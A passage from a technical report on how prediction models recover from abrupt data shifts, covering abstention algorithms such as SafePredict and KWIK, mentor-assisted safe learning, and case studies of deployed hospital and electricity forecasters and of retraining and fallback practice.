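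Calibrating on only the latest 100 errors shortened the dips in 24 of 28 settings where the average moved. When the spread changed, the longer collection of 250 errors did better in 27 of 35 settings. El Halabi and Brandt think smaller step sizes contributed to the short collection's slow recovery in those settings, because they had chosen much smaller step sizes for it at every delay.

Late feedback is most useful when errors resemble recent ones for longer than the delay. In simulations where each error was correlated with the one before, large step sizes worked best while the delay was shorter than the correlation time, which is how long the correlation takes to fall to about 37%. This is about 20 cases when neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95. Once the delay reached the correlation time, the best step size fell sharply, often to the smallest one tested, because the late results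 no longer helped to predict the next error. An abrupt, lasting shift has no correlation time, so a step size that suits a department's ordinary fluctuations may be far too small when its data suddenly change.

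## When should the system refuse to predict or ask for help?

When a prediction is too unreliable to use, the system can withhold it. For example, a doctor or a simpler rule can then decide whether to admit a patient, or the decision can wait. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) argues that no learner can have a performance guarantee under arbitrary shift unless it makes assumptions about the shift or is allowed to decline some cases. Choosing when to refuse is difficult, because a system that refuses every case makes no errors but is useless.

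### How SafePredict works

SafePredict, the algorithm by Kocak and colleagues, runs on top of any base predictor and controls how often the system issues its answers. It applies the exponentially weighted forecaster to just two options, the base predictor and a "dummy" that always refuses. The dummy's loss on every case equals the target error rate, ε. With a 5% target, a refusal costs 0.05, a correct prediction costs 0 and an error costs 1. The algorithm has three steps:

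1. Start with a prediction probability w, such as 0.5.
2. For each case, issue the base predictor's answer with probability w. Otherwise, refuse.
3. When the outcome arrives, work out the base predictor's loss, even if the system refused. Then update w, using a learning rate η:

new w = w e^(−η × loss) / (w e^(−η × loss) + (1 − w) e^(−ηε)).

With a 5% target, each error lowers the log odds of issuing a prediction, log(w/(1 − w)), by 0.95η, and each correct prediction raises them by 0.05η. Undoing one error therefore takes 19 correct predictions, whatever the learning rate η.

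If the base predictor errs on exactly 5% of cases, the rises and falls in w cancel. w moves towards 1 if the error rate is lower and towards 0 if it is higher. Suppose η is 0.5, w starts at 0.5 and the errors are evenly spread. If the base predictor errs on 3% of cases, the system refuses about 70 cases in total, however long the stream. If it errs on 10%, the system issues about 28 predictions before it almost stops predicting.

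### The error guarantee

The dummy loses ε on every case, and the forecaster's guarantee limits how far its total expected loss can exceed the dummy's. Both lose ε on refused cases, so those losses cancel. The expected number of errors among issued predictions is therefore at most ε times the expected number issued, plus the small excess the guarantee allows.

Let A be the expected number of predictions issued, V the variance of that number due to the random choices, and w₁ the starting value of w. For any target below 50%, Kocak and colleagues prove that the expected number of errors divided by A is at most

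ε + ln(1/(1 − w₁))/(ηA) + (1 − ε)²ηV/A.

With the best learning rate, this becomes

ε + 2(1 − ε)√(V ln(1/(1 − w₁)))/A.

For example, with a 5% target, w₁ at 0.5 and V at 100, the limit is 5.2% if the system issues 9,000 predictions and 12.9% if it issues 200. The result holds for any data and any base predictor, provided that, as with the forecaster, an opponent doesn't know the random choices in advance.

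The best learning rate depends on V, which nobody knows in advance. The practical version starts with a guess of V and keeps a running total of the true value. When the total passes the guess, the algorithm doubles the guess, divides η by √2 and resets w to w₁. This makes the permitted excess about 3.4 times as large as it would be if V were known.

Under a second theorem, the expected number of refusals is finite if the base predictor's long-run error rate is below the target and η doesn't shrink as fast as one over the number of cases. The result covers a model that starts badly and then becomes permanently accurate, but it doesn't establish how soon the refusals end.

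### Recovering from a long run of errors

A long run of errors can make w so small that the system keeps refusing long after the base predictor has recovered. With a learning rate of 0.5, each error lowers the log odds by 0.475 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.025. After 200 errors in a row, w falls from 0.5 to about 10⁻⁴¹ and then needs 3,800 correct predictions to return to 0.5. In the emergency department, that would mean about 18 days of needless refusals.

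Kocak and colleagues therefore give w a minimum, α. After each ordinary update, they set

new w = α + (1 − α) × updated w.

Weight shifting moves a share α of the dummy's weight to the base predictor's weight, w, after every case. It works like fixed share, but in one direction only. If α is 0.0005 and each correct prediction raises the log-odds of w by 0.025, w takes about 150 correct predictions to climb from its minimum to one half. It would take about 304 if the shift didn't also add to w after every case. The table assumes that w starts at 0.5 and that every prediction after the run is correct.

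| Errors in a row | Correct predictions to undo them, no minimum | With a minimum of 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 139 |
| 50 | 950 | 153 |
| 200 | 3,800 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 19,000 | 153 |

With the minimum, the length of the run hardly affects recovery time. Recovery takes somewhat longer if the base predictor still makes occasional errors. At a 1% error rate, with the errors evenly spread, undoing a run of 200 takes about 180 cases with the minimum and 4,750 without it.

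A fixed minimum would break the error guarantee on a long enough stream. If the base predictor is always wrong, a system with a minimum of 0.0005 issues at least 5 wrong predictions in 10,000 cases and 500 in a million, and its error rate stays at 100%. Kocak and colleagues avoid this by setting α in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of cases. With α at 5/T, the minimum alone accounts for about five predictions over a stream of any length. The term ln(1/(1 − w₁)) in the error bound then grows by about αT, or 5, which takes it from 0.7 to 5.7 when w₁ is 0.5.

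The smaller minimum lengthens recovery only a little. For a million cases, 5/T is 0.000005, and rising from that to one half takes at most about 490 correct predictions at the same learning rate. A hospital doesn't know how many patients it will use its model on, so it would have to choose a planning period. For one year at 208 visits a day, 5/T is about 0.00007.

### Tests against confidence-based refusal

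Kocak and colleagues first tested SafePredict on 12 artificial streams of 50,000 cases with a 5% error target. In the streams with change points, the base predictor's error rate switched between a low and a high level. They compared SafePredict with an ideal system that was given the true error rate at all times and predicted only when it was at or below 5%.

SafePredict's error rate on the predictions it issued stayed below 5.35% in streams where the base predictor met the target for long periods. A higher minimum let it issue more predictions, in some streams nearly as many as the ideal system. It refused more often when changes were more frequent. It refused almost every case when the base predictor was always worse than the target, but its error rate on the few predictions it issued could exceed 5%.

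The researchers then used 10,000 cases from each of three real datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), film reviews (IMDB) and news stories sorted by topic (Reuters). They changed the labels every 2,000 cases, so an image of a 3 might count as an 8 from then on. For the film reviews, they swapped "positive" and "negative". The base predictor was a neural network that they retrained every 200 cases on all the data so far.

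Kocak and colleagues compared SafePredict with confidence-based refusal, the more common method, which withholds a prediction when the model's confidence is below a threshold. They credit Chow with proving that this kind of rule gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the true probabilities are known. In their version, the system updated the threshold every 200 cases, choosing the lowest one that would have kept errors below 5% among the predictions issued on the latest 200.

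Refusing low-confidence cases left the error rate above the 5% target on all three datasets. A confidence threshold chosen before a change point relies on confident answers staying as accurate as they were, but a model can remain highly confident after a shift. On the digits and film reviews, SafePredict brought its error rate below the target, but it generally refused more cases than the confidence rule. The comparison somewhat favours SafePredict because it updated after every outcome, while the threshold could be up to 200 cases out of date.

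Combining the methods worked better than either alone. In the combined system, the confidence rule first withholds doubtful predictions, and SafePredict then decides whether to issue the rest. If the confidence rule refuses a case, SafePredict leaves w unchanged. Before the first change point, the combined system issued almost as many predictions as the confidence rule alone. It refused more afterwards, because the confidence rule was letting through too many errors.

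Mounting refusals may mean that the old data are out of date. In another version of SafePredict, if the average prediction probability over the latest 200 cases falls below 0.01, the system discards everything older and retrains both the network and the confidence rule on those 200 cases. This "amnesic" version issued the most predictions among the methods that met the target. In the 2017 version of the paper, Kocak and colleagues found the same ranking on the digits with a random forest, an 8% target and a single change point.

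The test suits the amnesic version unusually well. Changing the labels makes most old examples misleading, so discarding them loses little useful information. The change points also fall exactly on the boundaries between blocks of 200, so the latest block never mixes old and new labels. In a hospital, the latest block would often contain both, and a smaller shift would leave much of the old data useful.

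On the Reuters stories, the network never reached a 5% error rate. SafePredict issued an expected 16.44 predictions out of 10,000, and their error rate was far above the target. This is consistent with the theory, under which a system meets its target if the number of predictions it issues stays bounded. With so few predictions, the bound on the error rate for this version is above 100%. The failure did little harm in practice, because at most about 16 of the 10,000 cases received a wrong answer.

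### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average error rate over a whole stream, so it can allow a long run of errors after a period of good predictions. Suppose the base predictor errs on 1% of its first 10,000 cases, which is 400 fewer errors than a 5% target allows, and a shift then makes every prediction wrong. Whatever the learning rate, SafePredict's w falls to one half only after about 420 more errors. By then the overall error rate has just reached 5%, and the department has acted on wrong predictions for two days.

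A maximum for w would largely prevent this. Kocak and colleagues' general algorithm includes a maximum, but they set it to 1 so that the system predicts as often as possible. Their error bound doesn't depend on the maximum, so lowering it would leave the bound unchanged but cause more refusals. With η at 0.5, if the system moved 0.00005 of the base predictor's weight to the dummy after each case, about 13 consecutive errors would bring w down to one half. The system would refuse only about 0.3% of cases in the good period, which seems well worth accepting for a department worried about abrupt shifts.

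SafePredict's error bound also averages over its random choices, so a particular run may contain more errors than expected. The randomness also means that one of two identical patients may get a prediction while the other gets a refusal. SafePredict alone can't target its refusals at difficult cases because it uses only losses, not inputs. Suppose a model is always right on 80% of patients and wrong on half of the rest. Its error rate is 10%, so SafePredict with a 5% target would refuse nearly everyone, including the easy cases. The main reason to combine SafePredict with a reliable confidence score is that the system could then answer the 80% without error.

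Another requirement is the true outcome of every refused case. In an emergency department, staff can record what happened to a patient whether or not the system issued a prediction. But a lender gets no outcomes for the applicants it turns down. If the emergency department's system could update only on the predictions it issued, at a w of 0.0005 it would learn from one patient in 2,000, about one every ten days. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) proposes a refusal method that learns from partial feedback under arbitrary shifts. Late outcomes cause a similar problem, because SafePredict keeps issuing predictions at the old probability until the outcomes arrive.

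Finally, the guarantee puts no penalty on refusals. Suppose a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, because a doctor has to spend time on the case. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 20%. If the base predictor errs on a steady 10% of cases, a 5% error target makes SafePredict refuse almost every case, which is about twice as bad as using every prediction. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) gives refusals a penalty and includes it in the regret.

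The penalty for a refusal can also depend on the case. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies streams into which an opponent may insert cases, and counts a refusal as an error only on cases the opponent didn't insert. *Learning When to Stop* describes a related approach, PQ learning, in which a model learns from labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones. The model must make few errors on the new cases and refuse few of the old ones. This approach would suit a hospital whose inputs have shifted, but a model can't detect a change in the right answers from unlabelled cases.

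### Learners that must never be wrong

SafePredict allows a steady 5% error rate. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposes a framework, KWIK, in which every answer must be accurate and the learner may refuse only a limited number of times. An opponent may choose the inputs, and the learner sees the true outcome of each case it refuses.

The simplest method starts with a finite list of rules, one of which is perfect. The learner answers when all the remaining rules agree and refuses when they don't. After each refusal, the outcome eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with N rules refuses at most N − 1 times. The halving algorithm uses the same list but follows the majority, so it makes some mistakes.

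In an example from Li and colleagues, one customer at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer is there to prevent it. The learner sees which customers are present and has to predict whether there will be a fight. With 20 customers there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner refuses at most 379 times. If it memorized the result for each group of customers instead, it might have to refuse more than a million times.

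Random outcomes require many more refusals. Li and colleagues' method refuses 738 times before it estimates a probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If the emergency department used this method to estimate the share of patients who need a bed, it would get three and a half days of refusals at the start instead of an error spike.

The method offers no such protection after an abrupt shift, because it assumes that one rule stays perfect. It receives true outcomes only when it refuses to predict, and it stops refusing once it has found that rule, so it could not detect that the rule had become wrong. A deployed system would need to keep checking some of its predictions against true outcomes.

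### Trading mistakes for refusals

A learner that must never be wrong can need many refusals, even when the rules are simple. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 rules admits only one kind of patient. The learner has to refuse every new kind of patient until it finds the right one, which can take 999 refusals. If it is allowed one mistake, it can send everyone home until it is wrong, and it never has to refuse.

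*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies this trade-off for any finite list of rules that includes a perfect one. With N rules and at most k mistakes allowed, its algorithm refuses to predict at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k + 1)) times. The table applies this bound to 1,000 rules, except in the first row, which shows the KWIK limit, and the last, which shows the halving algorithm.

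| Mistakes allowed | Most refusals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 9 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake can greatly reduce the number of refusals. Suppose the learner refuses whenever at least 32 of the remaining rules disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each refusal eliminates at least 32 rules, so the learner refuses at most 31 times before making a mistake. If it follows the majority and is wrong, at most 31 rules remain, and it can finish with at most 30 more refusals and no more mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when you have only two eggs to break.

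Allowing the first mistake prevents far more refusals than allowing any later one. If a mistake is as bad as five refusals, allowing three mistakes gives the lowest worst-case loss in the table. This assumes that three mistakes are tolerable.

Keeping a list of every rule is often impractical, so Sayedi and colleagues also give faster algorithms for particular kinds of rules. Suppose a hospital admits any patient who has at least one sign from an unknown list, and there are 20 signs that might be on it. An ordinary learner may make up to 20 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues' learner predicts "admit" if any of the patient's signs is known to be on the list, and "send home" if all of them are known not to be. Otherwise, if the patient has exactly one undecided sign, it refuses to predict, and the outcome shows whether that sign is on the list. If the patient has two or more, it predicts "admit",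 and a mistake shows that none of them is on the list. The learner makes at most 10 mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and refusals combined.

These limits cover the whole stream, so they also limit any run of errors, but only while the perfect rule stays the same. After a shift, the learner would have to start again with a new allowance of mistakes and refusals.

### Asking for help when errors can't be undone

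Some errors are too serious to allow even once. If a system avoids an irreparable error with 99.9% probability for each patient, its chance of making no such error across 10,000 patients is less than 0.01%. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to prevent these errors, and the system can't learn to avoid them by trial and error.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies a learning agent that can ask a mentor what to do, such as a senior doctor in a hospital. For each case, the agent either acts alone or asks and copies the mentor's action. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of getting through the whole stream without catastrophe. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

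Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. Ordinary online learning requires only the average regret per case to approach zero as the stream gets longer. Plaut and colleagues require the total to approach zero, and also the share of cases on which the agent asks. Their result rests on four assumptions:

- The mentor is always available, follows a fixed policy and always has at least some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe.
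- What is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. The added risk of copying the mentor's action from another case is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two inputs. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore too.
- The agent can measure how far a new case is from earlier ones.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set that an ordinary online learner could learn. Either the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the opponent can't concentrate the inputs too narrowly.

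Plaut and colleagues prove that without the last assumption, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of cases will, in the worst case, cause a catastrophe with a probability that approaches 100%, even if the mentor is infallible. The proof divides the inputs into many sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently. The agent asks too rarely to cover most of the sections, so it has to guess in the uncovered ones and is wrong about half the time.

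The algorithm mostly follows the weighted forecaster, which chooses a policy from a finite set that approximates the mentor's possible policies and learns from questions asked at random. Before the agent acts on that policy, it looks for an earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If the nearest such case is farther than a set distance r from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The forecaster limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits the added risk of each departure to L × r.

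For a stream of T cases with n numerical inputs each, the total regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 1)), and the share of cases in which the system asks for help shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The table lists values of the second formula.

| Inputs per case | Share of questions over a million cases | Stream length for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million cases |
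| 2 | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁴² |

These are upper limits on the number of questions, and a real agent might need far fewer. But a hospital model has dozens of inputs, and at that size the limits are too loose to estimate the mentor's workload, so the theorem shows only that safe learning is possible in principle. The theorem allows the inputs to shift abruptly, since the agent asks for help whenever a case looks unfamiliar. It doesn't cover changes in the right answer for familiar cases, because it assumes the mentor's policy stays fixed.

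*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect what happens next. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help again approaches zero, even though the agent never gets to start over. This would be impossible without a mentor or some other assumption, because an untried action might lead to permanently high or permanently low rewards, and the agent couldn't tell which.

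Recognizing an unfamiliar case may be the hardest part in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* calls the assumption of perfect distance measurements unrealistic and describes an experiment with a video game. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several rules for when it should.

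Two simple rules worked best. Under one, the agent handed over control when its confidence in its next action was low. Under the other, it handed over with a fixed probability at every step. More elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than handing over whole levels at random. The fixed-probability rule worked only because the agent could run to the wall safely, so a late handover did little harm. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

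*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only follow a trained policy or do nothing, which is always safe but earns nothing. The policy works on familiar inputs, and its results worsen only gradually as inputs become less familiar. The agent can therefore explore cautiously outwards from familiar inputs, and its average regret approaches zero if the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source. If every input is far from anything familiar, as it might be after a large abrupt shift, the agent has no safe place to begin exploring, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can make average regret approach zero.

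## What has happened to deployed predictors, and how are they managed until they recover?

Published accounts of deployed predictors rarely cover an error spike from the change point to full recovery. Hospitals often learn outcomes late, and many studies compare whole years. Electricity forecasting is one of the clearest cases, because forecasters learn the actual demand within a day.

### French electricity demand in lockdown

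In March 2020, France closed non-essential businesses and ordered people to stay at home. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares several ways of updating the kind of model that EDF, the main French electricity provider, uses for its forecasts. The model, trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019, predicts demand for each half hour from the calendar, the temperature and recent demand. The table shows average errors as a percentage of actual demand.

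| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Next 53 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, never updated | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Corrected, all past data weighted equally | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Same correction, told of the break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Weighted mixture of up to 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model's error more than tripled in the first month because it kept predicting too much demand, and experts had to correct its forecasts. A correction that weighted all past data equally made almost no difference, since years of old data outweighed a few weeks of new data. It worked much better once the researchers specified that a break had occurred on 16 March.

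The mixture included a crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, this forecast had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the standard model's. But it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, and without it the mixture's error would have been 3.01%.

Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues also adjusted the French model using Italian data. This version did best on the first two days. But from mid-April its error was 6.09%, nearly twice the standard model's, because Italian demand recovered faster.

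The study gives no recovery time. In the second period, the error of the correction that included the break was within about 0.2 percentage points of normal, which suggests that most of the recovery took about a month. Real forecasts would have been somewhat worse, because the researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

### Hospital predictors during the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used commercial system that warns hospital staff about patients who may have sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of alerts before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9%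 to 21%.

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and their remaining patients were sicker. They also couldn't measure a recovery time, because the number of alerts was still rising when the data ended.

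*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than 5 million people. At the threshold the researchers studied, the score flags the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and they linked the decline mainly to the pandemic.

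Their yearly figures, however, suggest that much of the decline had little to do with the pandemic. The share fell from about 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, which was about two-thirds of the total decline. The 90-day outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just starting to affect US hospitals.

Most of the decline also seems to come from label shift. The score identified about 48% of the patients who went on to be hospitalized or die, at both the start and the end. But the share of all patients who did fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, which alone would lower 18.3% to about 14.5%. Retraining could have restored the old figure only by making the score better at ranking patients than it had ever been. The study has only one score per patient per year, so it can't show how quickly errors rose or whether they fell again.

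The AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, may not show such a decline. It is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC stayed stable for the veterans' score. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar pattern in models that predict death after surgery. In the first wave, the AUROC barely changed, but the trade-off between identifying patients who would die and avoiding false alarms became drastically worse.

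### Failures at installation

A newly installed model may receive data that differ from the data its developers used. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' kidneys and predicts which kidneys need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on 523 new kidneys and hid its predictions from clinicians. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

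The new patients were younger, and obstructions were more often on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format, which had changed from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the original model's AUROC to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.92 on another 711 kidneys. Kwong and colleagues report results for whole datasets, so their results don't show how long recovery took.

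Smaller drops may be more typical. *DEPLOYR*, a report on installing models in a hospital's electronic records, describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on historical data, possibly because some inputs were unavailable or recorded differently in live use. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts missed MRI appointments in Zurich. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test. One of its most important inputs was whether an appointment lacked a recorded reason, and such appointments became much rarer after training.

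None of these models learned from new cases during its silent test. Their poor initial performance therefore had a different cause from an online learner's early errors, and it would have continued until someone intervened.

### How common is degradation, and does retraining help?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* tested 128 model-dataset pairs and found that predictions worsened as the model aged in 91% of them. The error rose gradually in some cases, and in others it rose explosively even though the data changed only moderately and predictably. The 91% covers both patterns, so it isn't an estimate of how often error spikes occur.

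Regular retraining can prevent much of the gradual decline. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of visits to a children's hospital in Perth, which admits about 38 emergency patients a day. Without retraining, their model's average error in predicting daily admissions rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. The table shows averages over the whole simulation.

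| Retraining | Average daily error, beds |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Never | 7.69 |

Even weekly retraining did not prevent a temporary rise in error. The weekly model's average error rose from 2.0 beds in the second quarter of 2021 to 5.0 in the third, then fell to 3.1 and 2.2 in the next two quarters. The number of daily visits varied most in the quarter with the largest error, and Williams and colleagues found that this variability correlated strongly with error throughout. More frequent retraining might not have helped, because some days could have been hard to predict even with an up-to-date model.

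Retraining helped less in fraud detection. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), models' F1 scores, which combine the share of frauds found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 24% to 30% over four successive periods. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the original models but also declined.

After an abrupt shift, accuracy depends partly on when the model is retrained. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a limited number of retrainings. In one set, the correct rule changed abruptly halfway through 10,000 cases, and the model stayed fixed between retrainings. Average accuracy after the change was 70% when retraining followed a regular schedule, 61% to 62% when either of two kinds of alarm triggered it, and 49% without retraining.

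The alarms did badly partly because of false alarms. When a new model was ready almost at once, the rule that retrained whenever recent errors passed a threshold did so an average of 11.7 times before the change and never after it. Slower retraining improved its results because the rule could not start another retraining while one was in progress, which left some retrainings for the real change. These results depend on the strict limit on retraining and on outcomes being known immediately. When a simple linear model learned from every outcome, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining.

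### What to do after an alarm

There is less evidence on how to manage failing models than on how they fail. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that the evidence for automated retraining comes largely from historical or simulated data, not live use. The following sequence is therefore based mostly on reasoning and the cases above.

1. **Limit automatic actions.** The hospital stops the model from triggering anything without a person's approval, or pauses it altogether, as Michigan did. This is quick and easy to reverse, so it can start before anyone knows the cause.
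2. **Switch to a fallback.** An earlier model is a good choice if the latest update caused the problem. After a real shift, it may be even more out of date than the current model. A simple rule or a person can take over instead, but the fallback needs testing too. In France, treating every day as a Saturday was worse than using the failing model.
3. **Check the inputs and collect outcomes.** The kidney model needed a change of file format, and retraining would have been a slower way to find that out. If the inputs are sound, staff should promptly record outcomes for a random sample of patients.
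4. **Retrain.** If the right answers have changed, the new model should learn mainly from cases after the change.
5. **Test the new model silently.** It predicts live cases while the fallback remains in charge.
6. **Return it in stages.** The hospital uses the new model for a small share of patients, then for more if its errors stay low.

Extra outcomes are most informative where two candidate models disagree. If both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the outcome can't show which is more accurate. If the old and new models disagree on 12% of the emergency department's 208 daily patients, staff need outcomes for only about 25 patients a day to compare them. They still need the random sample to find out whether the better model is good enough.

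A silent test has to last long enough for outcomes to arrive. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, its length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. An old model can also keep running in parallel after a new one replaces it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, hospitals tuned the new sepsis model on data from their own past patients before introducing it, then kept the old model running silently. Running both makes it possible to check whether the new model is better.

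Staged return keeps a poor model in use while a better one waits for approval. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested staged return on eight real data streams and five partly artificial ones. Their system retrains only after an alarm, and only if it has enough outcomes and has measured a loss of accuracy. Each new model must then pass two trial stages, or the system goes back to the old one.

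When a retraining counted as no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stages improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. When a retraining counted as more, the full system clearly beat retraining at every alarm, retraining regularly and doing nothing on only four streams. For one abrupt shift, it did so when a retraining counted as about 240 to 960 errors. When outcomes arrived 800 cases late, a full cycle took about 6,390 cases, or a month in the emergency department.

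Returning to the old model protected against bad data less well than Sadeghian and colleagues had hoped. On a stream with subtly corrupted inputs, the system usually detected a problem and reversed an update, yet it still did worse than ordinary retraining. But they counted every error equally, and a hospital may reasonably accept a slower recovery if a faulty new model could cause rare but serious harm.

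### When is the new model good enough?

One simple exit rule is to check the new model on 59 cases and accept it only if it gets all of them right. A model with a true error rate of 5% would pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, and a model with a higher error rate would pass less often. Passing therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, meaning that a model with an error rate of 5% or more would pass less than 5% of the time. Checking 58 cases would not be enough, because a model with a 5% error rate would pass 5.1% of the time.

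In the emergency department, 59 patients arrive in about seven hours, and the last outcomes are known some hours later. But the rule rejects many good models. A model with a 1% error rate has only a 55% chance of passing. A longer test that allows a few errors gives the same confidence and passes more of the good models.

| Cases checked | Errors allowed | Chance of passing at a 1% error rate | At 2% |
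|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 70% |

The hospital must decide which cases to count before it sees the results. If it waits for 59 correct predictions in a row, a model with a 5% error rate will eventually pass, on average after about 390 cases, which is less than two days of patients.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of future cases, so the 59 patients should not all come from one afternoon. An overall error rate can hide a problem in a small group. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, testing it separately on 59 cases takes about 590 arrivals, or nearly three days.

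The rule can be misleading for rare outcomes. If 3.3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that never predicts it has an error rate of 3.3% and a 14% chance of passing. The hospital would need to check the model's error rate separately for patients with and without sepsis.

### Staff time and the cost of retraining

Human review is a useful fallback only if there are enough people to do it. If a doctor needs three minutes to check each prediction, checking one a day for each of 208 patients takes more than ten hours. Demand for review may also rise during an error spike, as it did when sepsis alerts increased by 43%.

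The number of alerts can burden staff even in normal conditions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the updated Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. When they counted warnings once per patient, 14.5% were correct. The model makes repeated predictions for each patient, and when they counted every prediction separately, only 4% of warnings were correct, or about 24 false warnings for every correct one.

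The Zurich hospital set the threshold for its missed-appointment model so that staff would have about ten patients to call each week. Over nine months they called 274 patients, and 58% answered. The patients they called missed 21.9% of appointments, compared with 22.0% for high-risk patients whom nobody called. The model could identify patients at higher risk, but the calls made no measurable difference overall. A fallback that relies on staff also needs a test of whether their intervention helps.

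Retraining too often can use up staff time as well. In the Perth simulation, a full retraining took only about five minutes on powerful computers, and monthly retraining needed a quarter as much computing time as weekly retraining. Checking each new model takes much longer. If a proper silent test lasts a month, a hospital that retrains weekly must either skip the test or leave most of its new models unused. Dasari found a similar bottleneck in simulations where retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520, so every other retraining was skipped.

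Frequent retraining also gives bad models more chances to pass. If a hospital tests ten models in turn, each with a true error rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes the 59-case test is about 39%. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proposes forecasting how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, then weighing the expected gain against the cost of retraining. This is sensible in stable periods, but an abrupt shift would probably make the forecasts unreliable.

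### What regulators require

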